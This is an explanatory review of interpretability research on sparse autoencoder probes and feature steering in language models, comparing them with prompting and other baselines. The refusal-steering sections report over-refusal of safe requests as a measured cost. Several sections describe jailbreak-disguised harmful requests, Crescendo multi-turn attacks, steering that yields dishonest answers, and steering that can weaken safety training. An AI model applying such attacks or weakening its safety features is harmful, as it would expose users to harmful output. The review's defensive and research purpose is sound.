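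One study compared two imaginary researchers, both of whom could use the other methods but only one of whom could also use SAE probes. For each task, both chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data, so that no method would look good just because it was picked for its test result. With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher who could use SAE probes chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having the option slightly lowered average performance.

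Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise. They tested training sets as small as two examples, very unequal classes and randomly flipped labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". Feature 122774 had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, where AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature isn't active on the French phrase.

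Those probes used only the last token, whereas the Qwen classifier checks for a feature anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a similar method, taking each feature's maximum over all tokens. This raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when they added a competing probe that learned which tokens to attend to. A probe of that kind would be a fair baseline for the Qwen classifier too.

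Features have helped find faults in datasets. One of the features that best distinguished AI-written from human-written texts was for punctuation, and it revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels, and a panel of three language models judged 25% of the labels wrong. Ordinary logistic regression could also uncover both problems. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the labelling errors.

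*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several promising SAE results that disappeared once the team found a strong baseline. Like SAEBench, the post warns that better reconstruction may not make a dictionary more useful. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) has an extreme example. After the researchers deleted half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with a method called Wanda, Google's dictionary still left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, up from 1.1%. They conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable at this level of pruning, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen from 64 to about 34,000, so little of the model's ability remained to study.

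### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from trying to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words. A stricter test used prompts from different sources and jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

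A linear probe reached an AUC above 0.999 on the stricter test. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To check whether the dictionary was losing information, the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored 0.048 lower on the stricter test than probes trained on the original activations, so some of the information the probes needed was in the reconstruction error. This may not be the whole explanation, because harmful intent might not consist of a few simple concepts, or the features for misleading patterns might be just as clear as the useful ones.

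The SAE did help clean the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful and harmless prompts well, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

After this result, Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They say the result alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge, and there were few convincing cases where SAEs beat good baselines. They planned to study models trained to deceive, reasoning models and the differences between versions of a model.

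The Gemma Scope 2 release is consistent with the March post, which all of the report's six authors had also signed. The post said that SAEs would remain one of the team's tools and could be especially useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. A dictionary can suggest something you hadn't thought of, whereas you need examples of what you are looking for to train a linear probe. McDougall and colleagues hope others will use Gemma Scope 2 to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour, and say they are less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE.

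### Choosing safety training data

The Qwen Team, which ran the training experiments, also developed both the models and the dictionaries, and the report includes no independent replication. The experiments do include baselines, which make the gains easier to judge.

One experiment used features to find gaps in safety training data for Qwen3 8B. The team looked for safety-related features that never activated on a sample of existing data. A language model then wrote new prompts from those features' labels, and the team kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. The resulting examples covered 99.74% of the target features, which is unsurprising given this selection.

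The model's behavior after training is the more useful test. Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the share of harmful requests the model handled correctly and the share of harmless requests it handled correctly.

| Safety training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 general synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
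| 4,000 existing, 4,000 feature-based synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With feature-based examples, the model was nearly as accurate as with 15 times as much existing data. But all of the gain over the other 8,000-example mixtures came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and harmful requests succeeded slightly more often.

### Penalising a language feature

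Multilingual models occasionally switch into the wrong language partway through an answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers but doesn't directly penalise this mistake. One team found that the raw value of the SAE feature for Chinese, before the SAE sets low values to zero, rises over the tokens leading up to an unwanted switch into Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switches less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect.

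Fine-tuning can build this suppression into the weights. For each token of text in other languages, the team adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · max(0, p − a)

Here p is the feature's raw value and a is its average raw value for the language of the text. For example, if a is −1 for English, a raw value of 2 adds 3λ to the loss, and a raw value of −1.5 adds nothing. With several Chinese features, the penalties are summed. The SAE is needed only during training.

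The table gives the percentage of answers with unwanted Chinese. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that the team applied after fine-tuning. The team doesn't explain what its "SFT+Penalty" baseline penalises.

| Model and number of training examples | Fine-tuning only | With GRPO | SFT+Penalty | With feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 210,000 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 110,000 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
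| Qwen3 8B, 210,000 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B, 110,000 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The gains are large for the small model. For the 8B model, the feature penalty is only slightly better than GRPO, and with the larger training set it prevents about three unwanted switches per thousand answers. The report gives GRPO's reduction in that case as 14%, but the ratios in the table imply 27%, compared with 31% for the feature penalty. GRPO did slightly better on switches into Russian in one setting. The feature penalty worked best for Korean, where it eliminated measured switches in one setting and cut them by at least 80% in the others.

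Results on general benchmarks were mixed. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the 8B model trained with the penalty scored 2.4 points higher on a coding test, but 2.1 points lower on a knowledge test and 2.9 points lower on a common-sense test. It's unclear how much the dictionary contributes until the same penalty is tested on a direction computed without an SAE, such as the difference between average activations on Chinese and other text.

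### Producing rare mistakes for reinforcement learning

Models also sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the model gets stuck in one answer in a thousand, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing such an answer, so the model has few chances to learn from this mistake.

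The team first tried steering to produce better answers, but steering wasn't enough to solve problems that needed precise reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent. Bad answers are easier to produce, and their fluency doesn't matter. To find features for repetition, the team compared the same token at its first and last appearance in a loop and looked for the features whose values increased most. Turning these features up caused loops, and turning them down reduced looping.

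Penalising these features could damage a useful ability, because they are also active when a model repeats a question at the user's request. Instead, the team steers one answer in each group towards repetition and leaves the rest unsteered, so that training can push the model away from looping.

The baseline was the same reinforcement learning method, a variant of DAPO, without the steered answer. In tests on about 10,000 separate prompts, training with the steered answer reduced repetition faster and further than the baseline for Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B. The team shows this only as curves and does not state the final rates.

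Multilingual mathematics scores rose by 5.6, 2.3 and 5.8 points over the starting models, while the baseline's scores changed by −0.3, +0.8 and +1.1. Instruction-following scores fell by 1.9, 2.1 and 0.7 points, which was worse than the baseline for the two larger models.

Without an SAE, the simplest way to create bad answers would be to copy a sentence many times. Such loops might be too unlike the model's own to teach it much, but the team didn't test them. The experiment supports adding examples of a rare mistake to training, but doesn't show that an SAE is needed to make them.

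## How feature steering compares with prompting and other methods

Prompting is the simplest way to make a model write about something. In a test with the Eiffel Tower, a system prompt did better than steering on every measure, but the test covered only one concept in one model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared feature steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several other kinds of steering vector, using 500 concepts at each of four places across two models.

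### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues steered the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 10 or 20, and Gemma 2 9B, at layer 20 or 31, using dictionaries from Gemma Scope. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for those dictionaries, so each concept comes with a feature that supposedly represents it. Some labels are hard to work into an answer, such as "technical terms and parameters related to errors and status in programming contexts".

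The methods that learn from examples get 144 of them per concept. GPT-4o-mini writes half of these as answers that include the concept, and the Gemma model itself writes the other half as ordinary answers. Each set of examples costs less than a cent.

In the steering test, the model answers ten AlpacaEval instructions at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength for the concept, and the other five give the score. A judge model gives each answer the three ratings from 0 to 2 that Louapre also used, for the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score is again their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give:

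3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give two examples from Gemma 2 9B. While steering on an alcohol feature, they asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model gave the right phrase, then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 overall, with 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. While steering on a China feature, they asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model described the sights of Beijing. This answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but scored 0 overall because it got 0 for the instruction.

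### What AxBench found

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept in its answers, and this prompt goes before the instruction. The fine-tuning baselines include LoRA, which trains small extra matrices that adjust the model's weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small adjustment to the model's activations. The last four methods in the table each steer along a single vector.

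| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
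| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The paper's subtitle is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Prompting outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by a wide margin. SAE-steered answers scored 0.165 on average, and since any score above zero is at least 1, at least 83% of them got a zero on at least one criterion. Difference in means led SAEs by much less. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it beat the SAE feature on only 52% of concepts, counting ties as half. Several other methods that learn a vector from examples, including the linear probe, did worse than SAEs.

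Prompting scores also rose with model size, from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE scores barely changed. The gap may well be larger in today's bigger models, which follow instructions better, but results from two small models aren't enough to establish that.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results partly to the labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. To correct for this, they used the training examples to choose the feature that best separated texts with each concept from texts without it. This raised the average AUC for detecting concepts from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. The features that best detect a concept are often not the ones that make the model write about it, as the input and output scores also indicate.

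The scores also depend heavily on the steering procedure. When Arad and colleagues ran SAEs on AxBench without filtering, they got 0.387 at layer 31 of the 9B model, compared with 0.140 in AxBench's own run. This unexplained difference between two unfiltered runs is about three times the improvement they got from filtering. In AxBench's own tests, clamping averaged 0.088, about half the score for addition.

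### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen describe their paper as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. Neuronpedia's labels come from language models, so they instead took theirs from the tags people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports. They look for the feature whose activity best predicts each tag.

For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, the feature "predicts" the tag. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the one with the highest match score:

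score = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature picks out, FP is the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, which depends on how common the tag is. Jørgensen and Hansen choose w to give the score the feature would have if one post in a thousand had the tag. If 1% of posts actually have the tag, w is about 10, so false positives count heavily.

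Suppose 100 posts have the tag "baseball". With a low threshold, the feature picks out 80 of them and 20 posts without the tag, while with a high threshold it picks out 60 of them and only 2 without it. The low threshold has the higher ordinary F1 score (0.80 against 0.74), but the high threshold has the higher adjusted score (0.67 against 0.42). A high threshold selects posts in which the feature is active on many tokens, and those are more likely to be mainly about baseball. This suits forum tags because people often don't tag topics that their posts mention only briefly.

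They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs. They tuned these settings on seven forums at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, and left the other four forums and layer 17 for testing. Finally, they clamped each chosen feature to 20 different values and rated the answers using AxBench's method. For several forums, the average score was about as high as AxBench's result for LoRA, but below prompting.

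### What explains the improvement

Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and Wu and colleagues write that they did the same for each concept in AxBench. But Jørgensen and Hansen describe this as a change from AxBench, which they say used the same strength for all features. They did use more data to choose each strength, testing 15 answers at each value compared with AxBench's five, so they were less likely to pick a poor strength by chance.

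This extra tuning probably explains little of the improvement. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench's low scores.

In their ablations, changing the dictionary's L0 made little difference, and removing the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly. When they kept the features their method had chosen but went back to the Neuronpedia labels, those features still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. So part of the improvement comes from the choice of features rather than the new labels.

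The choice of features also makes the two studies hard to compare. AxBench starts with a list of concepts and counts a failure whenever a concept's feature steers badly. Jørgensen and Hansen start with many possible pairs and keep the 50 best matches. Their result indicates how well you can steer with a well-matched feature, but not how likely you are to find one for the concept you need.

The tags are also easier concepts than many of Neuronpedia's labels. Prompting scored higher on them too, probably because a model can more easily write about "baseball" than about a long technical description. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might also have done better on the tags. The features therefore got a similar score to LoRA's, but on an easier test. A difference-in-means vector computed from the same tagged posts would have been a fairer baseline, but the study doesn't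 include one.

Feature steering scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in production than in research. They also think comparing it with prompting is somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

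The concept ratings may be too strict. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered on a feature for the tag "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge model gave it no credit for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some outputs higher than the judge model did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

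A more serious limitation is that the result didn't carry over to a second model. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same approach on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Llama Scope and could not steer it well.

### Learning a direction from labelled examples

If you have labelled examples, you can compute a steering vector without a dictionary. The simplest method is to take the model's mean activation on texts with the concept and subtract its mean activation on texts without it. You can also train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart and steer along its weights. In AxBench, both methods detected concepts very well, each with an average AUC of 0.94, but the probe was far worse for steering than the difference in means.

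Suppose, for example, that a concept adds 1 to the first of two numbers in an activation, and an unrelated property adds the same random amount to both. The best probe has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels out the unrelated property. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is what the concept adds. Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

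ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains a steering vector to make the example answers with the concept more likely and, at the same time, to detect the concept. Training the vector on its effect on the output is a likely reason ReFT-r1 scores much higher than SAE features, which are trained only to help reconstruct activations.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a more complex method, the recursive feature machine. The journal *Science* published this line of work in February 2026. The method starts from labelled prompts, sometimes as few as 64, and records the activation at the last token of each one. For each layer, it then works as follows:

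1. Fit a predictor that estimates the label of a new activation from the training activations, giving more weight to nearby ones.

2. At each training activation, compute the gradient g of the predictor, which is the direction in which its estimate rises fastest.

3. Average the matrices ggᵀ over all the examples to get a matrix M.

4. Fit the predictor again, now measuring the distance between activations x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), and repeat. Differences along directions that matter for the concept now count for more.

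5. Take the top eigenvector of the final M as the steering direction.

Averaging the matrices ggᵀ keeps information that averaging the gradients would lose. If the gradient is (2, 0) at one example and (−2, 0) at another, the average gradient is zero, even though the first coordinate matters at both. But ggᵀ is the same for both, with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the top eigenvector is (1, 0). The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses it using the correlation with the labels.

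To steer, Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of each layer's direction to every token at that layer. They can combine concepts by adding their directions, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. They report steering some concepts that earlier contrastive methods could not. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* says the *Science* study covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and kinds of expert. For "conspiracy theorist", the team used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When they strengthened this concept and asked the model about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth, it answered like a conspiracy theorist.

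These results aren't directly comparable to SAE scores, because steering every layer is a much larger intervention than changing one feature at one layer. A fair test would use the same layers and concepts for both methods.

### Comparisons from 2026

In some later work, steering beats prompting. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, who steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer in 32 languages. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance. Steering with a difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from raw activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features, while prompting scored about 67. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these scores don't show why the SAE version did worse. The cause could be the dictionary's coverage of languages, its quality or its reconstruction error. When Wong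 and colleagues filtered language features more carefully, SAE steering did slightly better than a vector from raw activations, so the outcome may depend a lot on the choice of features.

SAE features also did better in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), which aimed to make models reason step by step without being asked. The comparison vector was the average difference between activations on prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that ask for a direct answer, computed on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It improved accuracy less than the SAE feature did and transferred poorly to BBH, a different reasoning benchmark. The paper's explanation is that the vector also includes things specific to the mathematics problems. If so, a vector computed from several kinds of task might have been a stronger baseline.

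How you compute a steering vector can matter as much as which method you choose. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only which activations the vectors were computed from, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Vectors computed from the last token of the prompt had an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for vectors computed from activations averaged over the answer. A weak result for one vector is therefore poor evidence against the whole method, whether that method is a difference-in-means baseline or an SAE.

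Prompting is also no longer the best method on parts of AxBench. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations, outperformed both prompting and LoRA at layer 20 of both Gemma models. It beat prompting because its answers included the concept better, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant. In a separate test of instruction following, combining a prompt with activation steering was consistently more accurate than using the prompt alone, though the text became less coherent in some models.

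Another practical advantage of prompting is that it has no strength to tune. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to reduce this tuning for SAE features by predicting the strength from the dictionary's weights. They measured how close each feature's direction is to its neighbours and how many near neighbours it has. These measures partly predicted how much steering a feature needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. On Qwen3 8B, the measures predicted whether a feature would steer at all, but not which of the working features needed more strength. A sweep over strengths is therefore still necessary, but the weights may help you decide which features to try first.

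### When a dictionary is still useful

All the supervised methods need someone to name the concept first. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers behind the *Science* study, told MIT News that unsupervised methods are like "going fishing with a big net, trying to catch one species of fish", whereas his team uses bait. The comparison is fair if the user already knows which concept to look for.

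A dictionary can be more useful when you don't know what you are looking for. Researchers had not set out to find OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature or the question-mark feature that exposed a flaw in Google DeepMind's prompts.

The two approaches can also be combined. Wu and colleagues took a list of about 16,000 concepts from Gemma Scope's labels and trained a supervised vector for each, which gave better steering vectors than the SAE's own. At their prices, the training examples would cost roughly $130 in total. The drawback is that a vector trained this way represents the label, which may be wrong. For the feature labelled "references to coffee" that is also active on "coffin", the training examples would all be about coffee, so the new vector would not cover "coffin".

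## Side effects of steering a feature

Researchers have found that steering a feature can make a model worse at arithmetic or shift its answers to a political question unrelated to the feature, sometimes at strengths that leave the text fluent. AxBench's fluency ratings can't detect these effects because they measure only how much steering damages a single answer.

### Why the effect spreads

Steering a feature has side effects partly because feature directions overlap. If two directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, adding α units of one also moves the activation αc units along the other. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, c is typically about 1/64, so adding 10 units of one feature adds about 0.16 units of the other. Directions for related concepts can be much closer together. If c is 0.5, adding 10 units of one adds 5 units of the other.

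This spillover can make steering easier. Khan and colleagues steered on features connected with refusal and found that those with many close neighbours generally needed less strength to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They suggest that some of the neighbours promote refusal too. A feature that works at low strength may therefore be affecting several others, so using a low strength doesn't guarantee few side effects.

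Later layers then react to the altered activation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses an approximation for small changes. When you add α units of direction d, the value u of a feature in a later layer changes by about:

Δu ≈ α (g · d)

The gradient g measures how sensitive the later feature is to each number in the activation. It depends on the text, so the same push can raise the later feature on one prompt and lower it on another. For the toy direction (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the change is +0.2 when the gradient is (1, −0.5) and −0.5 when it is (0.5, −1).

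At high strengths, a third cause may be that the activation leaves the range the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) raises the possibility that adding a constant produces "extreme" or "ungrammatical" internal states, but doesn't measure this. This effect would be hard to separate from the other two causes, since a longer vector also increases the spillover and the reaction of later layers.

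### Anthropic's bias study

Five months after the bridge demo, Anthropic tested 29 features connected with social bias and political ideology, again in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team steered on each feature at nine factors from −20 to 20 and ran the same tests each time. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They used BBQ to measure nine kinds of social bias, and also asked the model for opinions on abortion and immigration.

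For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at factors between −5 and 5, which Anthropic calls the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA gave similar results. The study refers readers to Anthropic's earlier paper for details of its steering method. If the factor means the same thing in both papers, the bridge feature's setting of 10 was well outside the sweet spot.

Inside the sweet spot, many features had the expected effects. Raising the factor for a feature about anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% but also raised the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active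 on text about age.

Neither effect was detectable from the MMLU scores. MMLU tests general ability, so it can show that the model still works, but it doesn't measure whether the model's opinions have changed.

The link between abortion and immigration could come from overlapping directions or from the training text. People who oppose abortion may also be more likely to oppose immigration, so the model may be imitating a kind of speaker who holds both views. Anthropic also suggests that the concepts may be correlated. In preliminary experiments, prompts had off-target effects on the same two topics about as large as those of steering. This fits the training-text explanation better, since a prompt doesn't add a feature direction to the activation. If that explanation is right, even a dictionary with perfectly separate directions would not remove the effect.

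Deciding what counts as a side effect can also be hard. Turning up a feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, a level Anthropic treats as neutral. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. Someone who looked only at immigration might conclude that the feature had made the model more right-wing.

A feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" gave the most promising result. Steering it at a factor of 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A neutrality feature also lowered bias in all nine categories, though possibly with a slight loss of accuracy.

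The accuracy estimates were noisy because they came from 10 sampled answers per question, so the study could have missed small losses inside the sweet spot. The team also steered the whole prompt, so some of the effects may come from a change in how the model processed the question.

### Turning up refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model safer by turning up a refusal feature. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and trained their own dictionary of 24,576 features at layer 6. They had the model refuse one unsafe request and found 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each one to 12 on a sample of 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe requests the most.

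The table shows the full tests. Wild Guard contains safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised. Crescendo uses another model to prompt the target over several turns, with the aim of getting a harmful answer.

| Test | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Successful attacks (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
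| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so its lower accuracy came from wrong answers rather than refusals. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics, and the model chose option C far more often than any other.

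A system prompt about safety did much less damage than steering. It raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests to only 69.5%, but left MMLU at 68.0% and GSM8K at 83.5%. It also defended against Crescendo slightly better than steering did, though it tripled refusals of safe Wild Guard requests to 18.1%.

Steering on features unrelated to refusal can also reduce a model's abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a philosophy feature, some benchmark scores fell even further than they had with the refusal feature. A request for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles produced the claim that Alan Turing had created them. The losses therefore seem unlikely to come from a conflict between safety and ability.

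Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same tradeoff, and stronger steering caused a sudden loss of accuracy. Clamping one refusal feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8% to 72.8%, and GSM8K accuracy was 81.4%, slightly above the unsteered 78.9%. Clamping it to 3 raised refusals to 82.2%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 7.1%. MMLU accuracy was still 53.1%, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed most of the damage. GSM8K accuracy may have fallen further because its answers take many steps, and steering can introduce an error at any of them.

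O'Brien and colleagues also tried scaling the feature's raw value instead of clamping it, but MMLU accuracy still dropped drastically when the scaling factor was high. They don't claim to know the mechanism behind any of these losses.

Researchers have also found that steering can weaken a model's safety training in some cases.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Mathematics problems don't call for a refusal feature, so one remedy is to steer only when refusal may be needed. O'Brien and colleagues used a separate classifier to label each request as safe or unsafe, and clamped feature 22373 to 12 only on the unsafe ones. The model then refused 85.9% of unsafe Wild Guard requests and 9.1% of safe ones. Its accuracy was 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K, both close to the unsteered model's.

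This test probably overstates how well the method works, because the same researchers created the classifier and the Wild Guard prompts. A simpler option would be to return a standard refusal to every request the classifier flags, without steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reserving steering for borderline requests, where the classifier is uncertain.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) is about when to steer within an answer. It builds its steering direction from the features that differ most between texts with and without a behaviour, and predicts that such a direction will be less entangled with unrelated properties than a difference in means.

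The most detailed results for conditional steering come from Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, a paper accepted at the language-processing conference EMNLP. They argue that turning up refusal isn't enough if the features that support the harmful answer stay active. Their method makes two changes:

1. It lets the unsteered model begin an answer and uses gradients to estimate which features contribute most to that beginning. It then sets those features to zero throughout the steered answer.

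2. At the start of the steered answer, it adds to the values of features that are more active in refusals than in ordinary answers or harmful ones.

An optional gate turns steering on only for prompts that resemble harmful ones. It averages each feature's value over the prompt and measures the cosine similarity between these averages and the average difference in feature values between harmful and other prompts. The similarity must be above a threshold, which Ding and colleagues set so that few harmless prompts trigger steering.

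The method was tested on 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, such as running a crowdfunding campaign. The table gives percentages for Qwen3.5 4B, a base model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and "collateral effect" measures unintended changes to the model's output. CorrSteer-A is an earlier method that selects features by their correlation with the desired behaviour.

| Method | Harmful answers | Explicit refusals | Broken text | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Collateral effect |
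|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| O'Brien's method | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 6.2 |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 46.3 | 42.0 | 16.6 |
| REINS without the gate | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 35.1 | 26.4 |
| REINS with the gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 0.1 |

REINS produced far more refusals than the other methods, and little broken text. But without the gate, it also had the largest collateral effect and the lowest scores on both ability tests. Its choice of features made steering more effective, and the gate removed most of the side effects on other prompts. The other methods might benefit from a gate too, but only REINS was given one in the main comparison. A gate based on a linear probe might also work better, since probes detected harmful requests better than SAE features did in Google DeepMind's tests.

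The unsteered model gave harmful answers 90% of the time partly because an automated process had revised the requests until that model usually complied. On three other benchmarks, the unsteered model gave harmful answers to about half the requests, and REINS still did best overall. Ding and colleagues tested only small models. They released their dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3.5 2B and 4B as *REINS-SAE*, so others can repeat the work.

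A gate prevents side effects only on the prompts it leaves unsteered. It doesn't help when you have to steer every answer, for example to keep the model in a certain style throughout a conversation.

### Choosing cleaner features

You can look for a feature with fewer side effects. Duan tested whether you can predict side effects without steering, using 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added its direction at the last token of many texts and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the model's predictions. Duan also measured how consistent the effect on predictions was across texts.

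Duan then trained a simple regression to predict both measures from properties such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is and how strongly its direction affects the logits, and tested it on features not used in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be cleanest affected 26% fewer later features than those predicted to be messiest, for the same effect on the output. The difference was 13% in GPT-2 small and 4% in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-70M it wasn't statistically significant, but the features predicted to be clean did have more consistent effects.

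The property that best predicted spread differed between models, so you would have to steer on a few hundred features of your own dictionary before you could predict the rest. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which supports the worry that features that need little strength may have wide effects. The main experiments used only one strength, and the advantage in GPT-2 faded when Duan doubled it. Duan also counted changes in later features, not losses on tests such as MMLU, so it isn't clear how much ability this kind of screening would preserve.

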